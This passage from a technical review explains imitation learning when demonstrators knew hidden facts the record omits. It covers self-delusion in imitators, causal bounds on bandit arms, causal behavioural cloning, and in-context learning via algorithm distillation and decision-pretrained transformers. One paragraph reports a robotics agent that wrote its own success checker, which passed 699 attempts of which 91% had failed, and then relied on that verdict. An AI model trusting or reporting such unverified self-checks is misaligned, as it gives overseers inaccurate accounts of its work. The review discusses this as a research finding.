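where the product runs over all the steps. Treating the actions as interventions removes the terms P(aₜ | θ, hₜ), the chances that the demonstrator would have taken those actions. Now suppose that the demonstrator's actions depended only on what the recording shows:

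P(aₜ | θ, hₜ) = P(aₜ | hₜ).

These terms are then the same for every θ, so they cancel. Conditioning and intervening lead to the same belief, and the imitator's own actions add no false evidence.

The two treatments can agree even when the best arm is hidden from the imitator. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't know which arm is best either, and chooses based only on earlier pulls and rewards. The demonstrator's first pull is then equally likely to be arm 3 whichever arm is best, so an unrewarded first pull of arm 3 lowers the belief that arm 3 is best to 0.08 under both treatments.

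Lampinen and colleagues describe their work as complementing Ortega and colleagues', because it shows that passive imitation can succeed despite confounders. But the two papers deal with different kinds of confounders. In the graph experiments, a variable such as A could make D and E correlate, and the agent could discover this by forcing D and watching E. In Ortega and colleagues' examples, a hidden fact influences the demonstrator's choices. More experiments don't solve that problem, because the imitator misreads the experiments themselves.

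The graph expert fully meets the condition while it is experimenting, because it follows the same routine whatever the graph looks like. Only the results of forcing B are therefore evidence about what B affects, not the action itself, whether the expert or an imitator takes it.

The version with ten variables also meets the condition, but only because the agent can see the cue. The expert's choice of tests reveals which five variables are relevant, but the agent already knows this from the cue. If the recordings left out the cue, an imitator would have to guess which variables to test, and might then treat its own guesses as evidence that those variables were relevant.

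The exploitation phase is more doubtful, because the expert probably chose its final actions from the true graph rather than from its noisy trials. In the earlier example, D drives E slightly more strongly than B does. If the trials misled the imitator into forcing B, it could treat its own choice as proof that B was better, since the expert forced B only when B was better. It might then force B again in the second exploitation trial, even after a poor result.

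But the error can do little harm, because all five experiments come before it, only one decision comes after it, and B is almost as good a choice as D. Lampinen and colleagues did not test for self-delusion, but the agent's rewards were near-optimal, which suggests that any such error did not lower them much. An expert that relied on its own trials would have met the condition in both phases, as the odd-one-out expert does.

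### When observations reveal the hidden fact

Self-delusion also becomes less serious if the imitator can work out from its observations what the demonstrator knew. Suppose the slot machine has a label that names the best arm 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The label names arm 1, but the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. If it treats its own pull as evidence, its belief that arm 3 is best rises from 1% to 2%, when it should fall to 0.3%. This is still about six times too high, but the imitator will go on favouring arm 1, whereas without the label the same mistake made arm 3 the favourite.

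For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical settings, but they expect it to matter when observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In most of the model's training text, people who named an author knew who it was, so once the guess is part of the text, the model may go on to treat Maxwell as the author. If the prompt had included the paper's title page, the model wouldn't have needed to guess.

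Explanations in the recordings are not always enough to prevent this. Suppose the slot-machine expert announces "arm 3 is the best" before pulling it. The recording now contains the hidden fact, and the expert's pulls reveal nothing more about it. But when the imitator plays alone, it has to write the announcement itself. It will name an arm at random and then act as though an expert had named it, so it now mistakes its own announcement for evidence instead of its own pull. The explanations in the wand game avoid this problem because they follow from results that the agent has seen.

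### Self-delusion in trained models

Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion in a small transformer that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the padlock opens when all the switches match a secret code. The code for the first ten switches was the same in every game, and only the last five changed. The transformer learned from recordings of experts who knew the whole code.

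The model could learn the first ten settings but had to guess the last five. Whenever experts in the recordings flipped those last five switches, they got them right and the padlock opened. The model therefore tended to predict that its own guesses had opened the padlock too.

Douglas and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probability that the padlock would open and the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two agree and 1.386 when the model is certain of something whose true probability is 25%. They then trained the model further on its own games, labelled as successes or failures.

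| | Delusion measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After training on expert recordings | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| After further training on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

The further training removed most of the delusion but hardly improved the model's play. Perhaps the model could now recognise that it didn't know the code but still played like an expert, with no strategy for finding it. A player who sets the first ten switches correctly and then flips each of the others at most once tries no more than six of the 32 possible settings, which would open the padlock at most 19% of the time. To do better, the model would have had to flip switches back and keep searching, which the experts never needed to do.

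Further training on the model's own games reduces the delusion because its guesses in them are independent of the code. Douglas and colleagues prove that a model retrained on such data learns the correct probability of each result, averaged over the hidden facts. This doesn't require an expert, but the model has to act and someone has to record what really happened, so it is no longer passive learning. Recording the results is essential, and Ortega and colleagues warned that retraining will confirm a language model's delusions if its output is simply added to its training text.

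A model can also become more confident in guesses that contradict each other. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained a 19-million-parameter transformer on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. Both statements in a pair answered the same question, so the model could use the first to predict the second. The researchers then asked about the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, and presented the model's own guesses as the first answer.

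Seeing a guess that the digit was "seven" made the model about 11 times as likely to give that answer again. The same effect was about 4 times for "six" and 14 times for "three". The digit can't be all three, but the model treated each guess as though it came from someone who knew the digit.

Johnson and colleagues turned this weakness into a warning signal. If a model knows the answer, seeing it again should make no difference, so they calculate

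confidence = P(answer) / P(answer | another expert gave the same answer).

In the box game, a model trained on pairs of experts who knew where the prize was would give box 1 a probability of 0.5 at first, and 1 after seeing another expert open it. Its confidence would be 0.5, which correctly indicates that it is guessing.

Johnson and colleagues tested this signal on a larger model that imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would have led the model to cross at random when the patch was hidden. They restricted it to routes around the lake by rejecting routes with low confidence. They show sample routes but give no accident rate.

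The model was trained only on recordings, so recordings alone can sometimes reveal that an expert knew something the model doesn't. However, they must come in pairs that share the same hidden fact, such as two crossings of the lake with the same unsafe patch. The signal also indicates only when the model's guess shouldn't be trusted, and the lake happened to have a route that was always safe.

These measurements all come from small models and artificial tasks. A related failure occurred in a much more capable system that learned from its own attempts, without a demonstrator. *SEAR* (2026) describes robotics agents that accumulate memory across sessions. In one run, the agent used just 16 attempts to write a program that checked whether it had placed an object correctly. The program marked 699 later attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed.

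The agent stored the program's verdict as a fact, and every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but no such program scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores vary considerably between identical runs, so the program may not account for the whole gap. Like a self-deluded imitator, the agent treated its own unverified conclusion as independent evidence. It didn't mistake its actions for those of someone who knew more, though, so this isn't self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense.

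### Asking for a successful action

People often use a model trained on recordings to predict what a player who went on to succeed would do. This can cause a related error, even when the recordings include everything the players knew.

Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. In the recordings, the players choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them later choose a heart. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart.

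A model asked to imitate a winner will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would always win, because every winner who started that way chose two more diamonds, and the model would do the same. It usually avoids this better opening because most players in the recordings who started with a diamond didn't go on to win.

Training on the model's own games helps here as well. Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on every possible game of noughts and crosses, then had it imitate winners against an opponent who moved at random. With a win scored as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the model averaged 0.71 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of further training on its own games.

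## What can be recovered when the demonstrator knew more than the record shows

A learner can use recordings of a better-informed demonstrator to rule out some possible effects of its own actions, but not to determine those effects exactly. For a single decision, it can work out which effects are ruled out with simple arithmetic.

### Limits from a confounded record

Suppose a doctor chooses between treatments 1 and 0. The record shows each patient's treatment and whether the patient recovered, but not how ill the patient was. The doctor gave treatment 1 to 60% of patients, and 80% of them recovered. The other 40% got treatment 0, and 30% of them recovered.

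How many patients would recover if everyone got treatment 1? The 60% who did get it contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The record doesn't show how the remaining 40% would have fared on treatment 1. At worst none of them would have recovered, and at best all of them would have, so the answer lies between 0.48 and 0.88. The same reasoning works for any action x and outcome y:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

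Here P(x, y) is the share of all cases in which the demonstrator chose x and outcome y followed, and 1 − P(x) is the share in which the demonstrator chose something else.

| | Share of patients | Recovered | Lowest possible rate if everyone got it | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the record which treatment is better. If the doctor's choices had nothing to do with how ill the patients were, treatment 1 is better, with a cure rate of 0.80 against 0.30. But it is also possible that treatment 0 would have cured everyone who got treatment 1, and that treatment 1 would have cured nobody who got treatment 0. In that case treatment 0 is better, with a cure rate of 0.72 against 0.48. With more records, we could estimate the limits of each range more precisely,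 but they would not move closer together.

Suppose the doctor always picked the treatment more likely to work for each patient. Then neither treatment, given to everyone, could beat the doctor's own success rate of 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. The ranges shrink to 0.48–0.60 for treatment 1 and 0.12–0.60 for treatment 0, but they still overlap, so we still can't tell which treatment is better overall.

Bareinboim and colleagues trace these limits to work by Manski in 1990, and note that nobody can improve on them without further assumptions or data. The gap between the limits is 1 − P(x), so they are loose for any action the demonstrator seldom took. On the slot machine with five arms, the expert's first pull is arm 3 in 20% of recordings and pays out in 55% of those, so the limits for arm 3 are 0.11 and 0.91. The correct figure for a learner that doesn't know the best arm is 0.35, which lies between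 them, but so do most other possible values. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes how to tighten the limits when the distribution of the hidden variable is known. In the doctor's case, this would mean knowing how many patients were severely ill, but not necessarily which ones.

Without such extra knowledge, these limits can never prove one action better than another. The highest possible rate for action a is at least 1 − P(a), the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose something else. Those cases include every case in which the demonstrator chose b, so 1 − P(a) is at least P(b). P(b) is in turn at least P(b, y), the lowest possible rate for b. To find out which action is better, a learner has to try them.

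### Shortening the learner's own trials

The limits can make those trials much shorter. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave the limits to a learner playing a two-armed slot machine. The learner used a standard method that estimates each arm's success rate optimistically, as the highest rate still plausible given the trials so far. It pulls the arm with the higher estimate, and that estimate falls if the arm succeeds less often than estimated.

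Zhang and Bareinboim capped each arm's estimate at the upper limit from the record. In one simulation, the better arm paid out 66% of the time and the worse arm 36%, and the upper limit from the record was 51% for the worse arm. An ordinary learner has to pull the worse arm repeatedly to find out that it is worse. With the cap, the worse arm's estimate cannot exceed 51%, so the learner doesn't pull it as long as the other arm's estimate is higher.

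They compared this learner with one that ignored the record and one that treated the recorded results as its own trials. They also tested each version with Thompson sampling. The table gives the average reward lost over 5,000 trials, compared with always pulling the better arm.

| Use of the record | Optimistic estimates | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| To set limits | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| Not at all | 17.97 | 8.14 |
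| As if the results were the learner's own | 1,499.70 | 1,499.99 |

Each pull of the worse arm costs 0.30 on average, so a learner that always pulled it would lose 1,500. The learners that trusted the record therefore pulled the worse arm almost every time. The published limits imply that the better arm had succeeded in only about 10% of its recorded pulls, against about 30% for the worse arm. With 5,000 such records counted as its own experience, a learner had almost no reason to try the better arm and find out that the record was misleading. (The published limits can't be exactly right, because the two gaps add up to 1.03 when they should add up to 1. But the worse arm's upper limit is so far below 66% that this hardly matters.)

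Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme example. Their demonstrator chose arm 1 in 80% of cases and succeeded in 12.5% of those. In the other 20% it chose arm 0 and never succeeded, yet arm 0 was the better arm by 30 percentage points. This is possible because the demonstrator chose arm 0 only when that arm was going to fail. The limits allow for this, since they put arm 1's success rate between 0.1 and 0.3 and arm 0's anywhere from 0 to 0.8. A learner that used these limits settled on arm 0 almost immediately.

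When Bareinboim and colleagues reduced arm 0's advantage to 10 points, arm 1's upper limit rose above arm 0's true success rate, and the limits then made almost no difference. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023) reports the same pattern with six arms. Two arms had the same success rate, but the limits saved trials only on the one whose upper limit was below the best arm's rate.

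A record that contains some randomisation can support stronger conclusions. Suppose a trial invites patients at random to take a drug, and the patients then decide for themselves. The invitation is an instrument, meaning that it influences the action, is unrelated to the hidden variable, and affects the outcome only through the action. In a simulation of this kind by Zhang and Bareinboim, the record bounded the expected reward of one arm between 0.48 and 0.61 and that of the other between 0.70 and 0.83. These ranges don't overlap, so the learner could choose the better arm from the first pull and lost no reward to exploration.

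Bareinboim and colleagues also derive limits for a series of decisions, such as two stages of treatment. In their example, the demonstrator gave one group of patients the same first treatment about 98% of the time. The chance that these patients would reach a certain state afterwards was between 0.419 and 0.434 for that treatment, and between 0.007 and 0.992 for the alternative. Recordings of a consistent demonstrator therefore provide good information about its usual action but almost none about the alternatives, which an experimenter would most want to learn about.

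### When copying can match the expert

A learner may not need to know what each action does if the demonstrator was good at the task. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline records in which prices and sales both surge during the holidays. A learner could wrongly conclude that higher prices sell more tickets, but imitating the airline's staff might still work if they knew how to set prices.

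Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when it does for a single decision. The imitator knows the causal graph but not the strength of the effects, and it may never see the outcome. Zhang and colleagues asked when it can find a rule that is certain to produce the same distribution of outcomes as the expert, in every system with that graph. The test has two steps:

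1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action X. Any remaining connection between X and the outcome Y runs through the expert's reasons for acting.
2. Look for a set of variables Z, all visible to the imitator when it chooses, that blocks every remaining connection. Once Z is known, the expert's action must carry no further information about the outcome in this reduced graph.

If such a set exists, the imitator should copy P(x | z), the distribution of the expert's choices given those variables. Zhang and colleagues proved that if none exists, no rule can match the expert in every system with that graph.

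They illustrate this with drone recordings of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds (Z) and a driver's acceleration (X), but not the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver also uses.

| What the tail light affects | Connections left after step 1 | Can the imitator match the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's action and the outcome | X ← L → Y, which nothing visible blocks | Not in general |
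| The driver's action only | Only connections that Z blocks | Yes, by copying P(x \| z) |

In a simple case of the first graph, Z and L are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The right action is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and is always right. Whatever Z is, the driver's choice looks random in the drone's recording, so a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour is right only half the time. No other rule based on Z does better.

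Ordinary behavioural cloning is safe when the imitator sees everything that influenced the expert's choice, as it does in the wand game. An explanation that mentions the tail light would also make cloning safe in the first graph, but only if the imitator has the same information when it drives.

Giving the imitator more information can make it perform worse. In another motorway example, the drone also sees whether a car on the left is braking. That car's driver reacts to the same tail light as the expert and to the weather, which also affects the outcome. The expert ignores the car on the left, so the expert's speed does not depend on the weather. But the car's braking helps to predict the expert's speed, because both drivers react to the tail light. An imitator that uses the braking will therefore react indirectly to the weather, which the expert never did.

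Zhang and colleagues measured how far each imitator's distribution of outcomes was from the expert's, with 0 meaning no difference. The imitator that ignored the car on the left scored 0.0018, and the one that used all the variables scored 0.2937. The outcomes were synthetic, and the researchers supplied the correct graph.

Even if the graph fails the test, the recorded numbers may show that an imitator can match the expert. Suppose a drug works only by changing the level of a substance in the blood, W, and a hidden variable influences both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery. If the record includes W and the outcome, the drug's effect is

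P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w | x) × Σ P(y | w, x′) × P(x′),

where the first sum runs over the blood levels w and the second over the actions x′ that the doctor may have taken. The first part is the effect of the drug on the blood level. The second is the effect of the blood level on recovery, averaged over the doctor's usual choices to remove the hidden variable's influence.

In Zhang and colleagues' numerical example with this graph, the expert succeeds 82% of the time. The formula shows that always choosing action 0 does equally well, so the imitator can match the expert. Choosing each action as often as the expert did would succeed only about 70% of the time. The imitator can match the expert here only because the expert's hidden knowledge gave it no advantage over the best fixed action. In another of their examples, with the same graph but different numbers, the expert always succeeds, while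 no imitator can do better than 50%.

In 2026, Bareinboim and colleagues still present a graphical condition as the complete test for behavioural cloning. They also describe how an imitator that knows something about the form of the reward can outperform the expert by looking for actions that bring more reward, instead of copying the expert's choices.

### What the expert knew and noise it did not see

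A recording can also leave out things that the expert didn't know. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate the two cases because they require different solutions. In their example, airline staff set profit margins based on the season and upcoming events, which the dataset doesn't include. The final ticket price also depends on operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin. The recorded action is therefore

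recorded action = expert's intended action + noise.

A good imitator should try to infer the season, because the expert responded to it, but should not reproduce the noise. To infer the season, Shao and colleagues use the history of states and actions, which may contain clues to it. The imitator learns the expert's average intended action given that history.

The noise is harder to remove because it may affect both the state and the action. Consider an invented case in which the expert raises the price by 2 for each extra unit of demand. High operating costs last for several weeks, so they raise this week's price directly and have already reduced demand through last week's price:

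demand = earlier demand − costs

recorded price = 2 × demand + costs

If earlier demand and costs vary independently and by the same amount, then when demand is one unit higher than usual, costs are half a unit lower on average. The recorded price is then only 1.5 higher, so a behavioural clone learns to raise the price by 1.5 instead of 2. More recordings would make this estimate more precise but would not move it towards 2.

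Shao and colleagues solve this by using the older part of the history as an instrument. When earlier demand is one unit higher, costs are the same on average, demand is one unit higher and the price is 2 higher, which is the expert's rule. In general, they look for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ is the history up to now and hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps ago. The policy's errors must average zero whatever the older history was. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to predict the recent history and the action from the older history, then fits a policy to these predictions.

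The method needs only a fixed set of recordings, but it makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the noise is unrelated to noise from k or more steps earlier, and k, or an upper limit for it, must be known. If k is large, the older history is only weakly related to the current state, so the instrument is weak. The second is that the noise adds to the intended action. Without this assumption, as Shao and colleagues point out, the recordings can provide only upper and lower limits.

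A proven bound limits how far the imitator can fall short of the expert. In a simulated ticket market, methods that did not separate the two kinds of hidden variable failed to imitate the expert. DML-IL did better than earlier causal methods in that market and in simulated control tasks.

However, removing the noise does not by itself prevent self-delusion, because the policy still infers the season from a history that includes the imitator's own actions.

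### Inferring the hidden fact while acting

In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) try to prevent self-delusion directly. In their example, human drivers have read the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice. A self-driving car that copies them without the forecast could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. Vuorio and colleagues expect the error to be worst when the hidden fact always affects the expert's actions but only sometimes affects what happens next. Ice is an example if the driver always slows down for it but it affects the car's motion only during braking.

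Their practical method adds a period of exploration to the recordings:

1. The imitator acts in the real environment, and a second model learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds.
2. This model infers the hidden fact in each of the expert's recordings.
3. The imitator learns to copy the expert's actions given the inferred fact.
4. At test time, the model updates its inference as the imitator acts.

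The imitator doesn't know about the ice when it explores, so its actions provide no false evidence about the ice. The method requires no rewards and no further help from the expert. Vuorio and colleagues report that it outperformed ordinary cloning in several simulated control tasks. But the imitator has to act before training is complete, so this is no longer passive learning.

They also prove that recordings alone can be enough in an idealised case. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each recording. There must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, and every action must occur infinitely often in every situation. On the slot machine, the hidden fact is which arm pays out 75% of the time, and a very long recording reveals it because the expert pulls each inferior arm 10% of the time.

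A new imitator can compare its own results with the success rates in each recording and copy the experts whose machines fit best, which in effect treats its own pulls as interventions. If it pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, it gives a weight of 0.25 to each recording in which arm 3 is the best arm and 0.75 to each of the others. Since arm 3 is best in one-fifth of the recordings, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being best falls to 8%, which is correct.

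This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues' conclusion that more recordings don't solve the problem in general. In the box game, each recording ends after one choice, so no recording shows what was in the other box. Vuorio and colleagues' proof also assumes that the expert keeps choosing worse actions often enough for the recordings to show their effects, so it doesn't cover an expert that always pulls the best arm, however long the recordings are.

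Swamy and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, also studied a hidden fact that stays the same throughout an episode. According to Vuorio and colleagues, the paper analyses how far an imitator can fall short of the expert under ordinary cloning, DAgger (which consults the expert during training) and inverse reinforcement learning (which looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and trains the imitator to earn it).

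Swamy and colleagues favour inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the expert's help during training. But the imitator must act in the environment or a simulator and keep relearning as the estimated reward changes. Vuorio and colleagues argue that this makes training less stable than with their own method.

The demonstrator could also be present when the system acts. Bareinboim and colleagues consider systems that see what a person is about to do before choosing an action. The person's intention may reveal something the system can't observe, even if the intended action is a bad one. In one of their examples, the best policy was always to do the opposite of what the person intended, which earned more than any policy that ignored the person.

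| Approach | What it needs besides recordings | What it assumes about the hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| Vuorio and colleagues, proof | Nothing | Fixed in each recording; infinite recordings show every action in every situation |
| Vuorio and colleagues, practical method | The environment | Fixed in each episode; the environment's responses reveal them |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The environment or a simulator | Fixed in each episode |
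| DAgger | The environment and an expert | Fixed in each episode |
| Shao and colleagues | Nothing | Noise adds to the action and is unrelated to noise k steps earlier; history contains clues to what the expert knew |
| Bareinboim and colleagues, with a person present | The person's intended action at each step | The intention reveals something about them |

An imitator that draws the right conclusions from its results may still not seek out the most useful results. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that their imitator isn't guaranteed to identify the hidden fact as quickly as possible, and that doing so may require deliberate exploration. Experts who already know the fact seldom demonstrate such exploration, just as they seldom press the button that reveals the best arm.

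## Recordings of a learner improving, compared with recordings of success

Recordings of a beginner contain mistakes and failed tests that recordings of an expert lack, and an imitator may need these to learn how to explore.

### Behavioural cloning on the blicket task

Imitation did badly in an early trial on the blicket task, in which a learner has to find out which objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a machine with three objects and described them to the models with symbols instead of pictures. At each step, a model could either put any combination of objects on the machine to see whether it lit up, or stop testing and start a quiz about which objects were blickets. Each right answer added 1 point and each wrong one subtracted 1, so a perfect score was 3 and guessing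 would average about 0.

Some of the training recordings came from a policy that acted at random. At each step it had an even chance of starting the quiz, so about half of these recordings contained no tests before the quiz. Kosoy and colleagues therefore made more random recordings in which the policy had to explore for 5, 10 or 15 steps before the quiz. They also recorded agents that had learned the task by reinforcement learning.

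They trained two imitators on each set, an ordinary behavioural clone and a decision transformer. The decision transformer receives the recent history and a target total reward, here 3. The table gives average scores over 100 runs.

| Recordings | Decision transformer | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Random, after 5 steps of forced exploration | 2.06 | −0.16 |
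| Random, after 10 steps | 2.16 | 0.14 |
| Random, after 15 steps | 2.37 | 0.04 |
| Four agents trained by reinforcement learning | 0.14 to 0.74 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

The clone did no better than guessing, whatever it trained on. It was a simple network without a memory and apparently chose each action from the current observation alone, so it could not have used its test results even if the recordings had contained perfect experiments. Lampinen and colleagues' imitator, which succeeded on causal graphs, had a memory that covered the whole episode.

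The content of the recordings also mattered. The decision transformer learned far more from recordings of random tests than from recordings of the trained agents, which Kosoy and colleagues think explored too little. They list the forced exploration as a property of the training data, but their main text doesn't make clear whether the models also had to explore before the quiz at test time. If the models did have to, the decision transformer may have learned to interpret tests without learning to run them.

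### Copying a learner's whole history

Another way to get exploration into the recordings is to record a system while it is still learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did this in four steps:

1. A reinforcement-learning algorithm starts from scratch on one task, such as finding a hidden goal in a room. The researchers save every observation, action and reward, from its first clumsy episodes to its last successful ones.
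2. They repeat this on many tasks, with a new learner each time.
3. A transformer trains to predict each recorded action from the history before it, which spans several episodes. Its loss is −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to step t, including the current observation.
4. The transformer then acts in a new task. Its weights no longer change, and its history is empty at first. Each action and its result join the history from which it predicts the next action.

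This is behavioural cloning, and the transformer learns passively, although the source learners were active. It has to predict actions that get better from one episode to the next, which requires working out from the history what the source learner had found so far and what it would do differently as a result. If the transformer's own play improves in step 4, that improvement must come from the history, because nothing else changes.

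Laskin and colleagues mostly used tasks in which the agent can find the goal only by trial and error. In Dark Room, the agent observes its position on a 9 × 9 grid but not the goal's, and it has 20 steps per episode. Dark Key-to-Door adds an invisible key that the agent must find before an invisible door, so there are 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, the agent searches for a hidden platform in a three-dimensional pool and observes only images.

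The transformer improved over successive episodes in all of these environments. In Watermaze, it came within 13% of an agent that had learned to explore by acting during training. On a slot machine with ten arms, rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms during training and even-numbered arms in the test. The transformer still did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied, and it adapted better than the agent trained by acting.

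Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer of the same design on equally long histories that contained only episodes from fully trained experts. Its performance stayed flat or declined in Dark Room, a larger Dark Room and Watermaze. An expert walks straight to the goal, so these recordings never show anyone searching for it. In Dark Key-to-Door, this transformer improved slightly because it sometimes happened to start near the key.

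Laskin and colleagues also gave both transformers a history of episodes from a partly trained agent in a new task. The transformer trained on experts kept playing at about that agent's level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. It got there sooner when the partly trained agent was better.

The transformer can learn faster than the agent that produced its training data. In one experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each 2,000-episode history. Performance then rose more from one episode to the next, and the transformer learned to improve at that faster pace.

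Shortening the histories has a drawback in theory, because the source learner's choices depended on all its episodes, including the nine in ten that the transformer never saw. The main experiments had a similar problem. Up to 100 copies of the source learner shared what they learned, but each saved history followed only one of them. That copy might turn towards the goal because another had found it, so an imitator could mistake its own turn for evidence of where the goal is. The near-optimal results suggest that this did little harm here, perhaps because the imitator can soon tell from the rewards whether its guess was right.

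### How much history and how many tasks

A transformer can only learn from improvement that fits into its context, the stretch of history it can take in at once. Laskin and colleagues varied the context length in one of the grid environments. The first signs of learning appeared when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four.

A short context also causes problems after training. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) interrupted a slot-machine game after 50 pulls with a series of random actions that earned nothing. A transformer with a short context lost its earlier results and had to explore the arms again. A transformer with a long context coped with an interruption of 50 steps, the length used in training, but did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps.

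Ma and colleagues' own model, which compresses older history into a small, fixed number of summary vectors, matched the source algorithm at both of the longer delays. An experimenter would face a similar delay if an early test result became important only much later.

The number of training tasks also mattered. On Dark Key-to-Door, Laskin and colleagues found that models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in new tasks, and those trained on 37 to 151 learned only weakly. The best models had trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of all possible tasks. Lampinen and colleagues' imitator likewise needed recordings from many different causal graphs.

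### Predicting the best action from someone else's trials

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without showing it anyone's progress. Each training example for their decision-pretrained transformer has three parts:

- a set of interactions with one task, each consisting of a state, an action and its result
- a query state from the same task
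- a label giving the best action in the query state

The transformer learns to predict the label from the other two parts. In a new task, it starts with an empty set of interactions, draws an action from its predicted probabilities, and adds the result to the set.

The transformer explores even though no label demonstrates exploration. When several actions could still be the best given the interactions so far, it gives each of them some probability, and sampling its actions from these probabilities leads it to try them. As results come in, the probabilities concentrate on one action.

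On slot machines with five arms, the decision-pretrained transformer did as well as algorithms designed for exploration. Lee and colleagues then tested it in a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, with goals absent from its training data. Given interactions from random play, which had earned an average reward of 1.1 per episode, it earned 61.5. It also solved new tasks faster than a transformer trained by algorithm distillation. In a later comparison by Ma and colleagues, the decision-pretrained transformer did better than theirs in Dark Key-to-Door but worse in Dark Room.

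The transformer can also outperform the algorithm that gathered its training interactions. In one experiment, the arms shared underlying features, so the result of pulling one arm contained information about the others. The algorithm that gathered the interactions did not use this information, but the transformer learned to use it and nearly matched an algorithm that was given the features in advance.

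Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, their method is equivalent to posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. For a single choice, the transformer's probabilities are

P(a | s, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(a is best in s | τ),

where D is the set of interactions, s is the query state and the sum runs over the possible tasks τ. Drawing an action from these probabilities is the same as drawing a task that is plausible given the data and taking the best action for it.

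The proof assumes that the transformer fits its training data perfectly and that the data cover every situation it will meet. It also assumes that the actions in D depended on the task only through the states and results visible in D. The guarantee of good performance also requires that no test task was much rarer in training than in testing.

For tasks with several steps, the proof requires a change to the training, in which the transformer also receives some earlier states labelled with their best actions. During a test episode, the transformer's own actions replace these labels, so it treats its earlier choices as an expert's. This self-delusion is useful because it keeps the transformer searching towards one possible goal for the whole episode instead of switching goals at every step. The episode is then added to D as ordinary interactions, which removes the false evidence.

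### Why the labels need not cause self-delusion

The transformer has to predict labels from someone who knows the hidden fact, but its history never contains those labels. It therefore avoids the error that Ortega and colleagues described.

In Ortega and colleagues' slot machine, the best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the interactions come from random pulls, the choice of arm doesn't depend on which arm is best, so the outcome is the only evidence. Among examples that contain a single unrewarded pull of arm 3, arm 3 is labelled the best in about 8%, and the transformer learns to predict that probability. The prediction is also correct when the transformer itself pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, because its choice doesn't depend on which arm is best either.

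If the expert who pulls the best arm 60% of the time had supplied the interactions as well as the labels, the figure would be 33%, and the self-delusion would return. But Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on interactions with a high share of expert actions did better than the original when the test data also contained many expert actions. In such data, an arm's popularity is evidence that it is good.

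Counterfactual teaching, Ortega and colleagues' remedy, also keeps the expert's answers out of the learner's history, but it needs an expert who can respond while the learner plays. Lee and colleagues proved that recordings can be enough. Any two sources of interactions lead to the same trained model if neither acted on hidden knowledge and both cover the same possible histories. Old recordings of another agent's pulls can therefore replace the learner's own during training. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) reaches a similar result in a broader framework. What a transformer learns to imitate generally depends on who gathered the interactions, but this is not the case for the decision-pretrained transformer.

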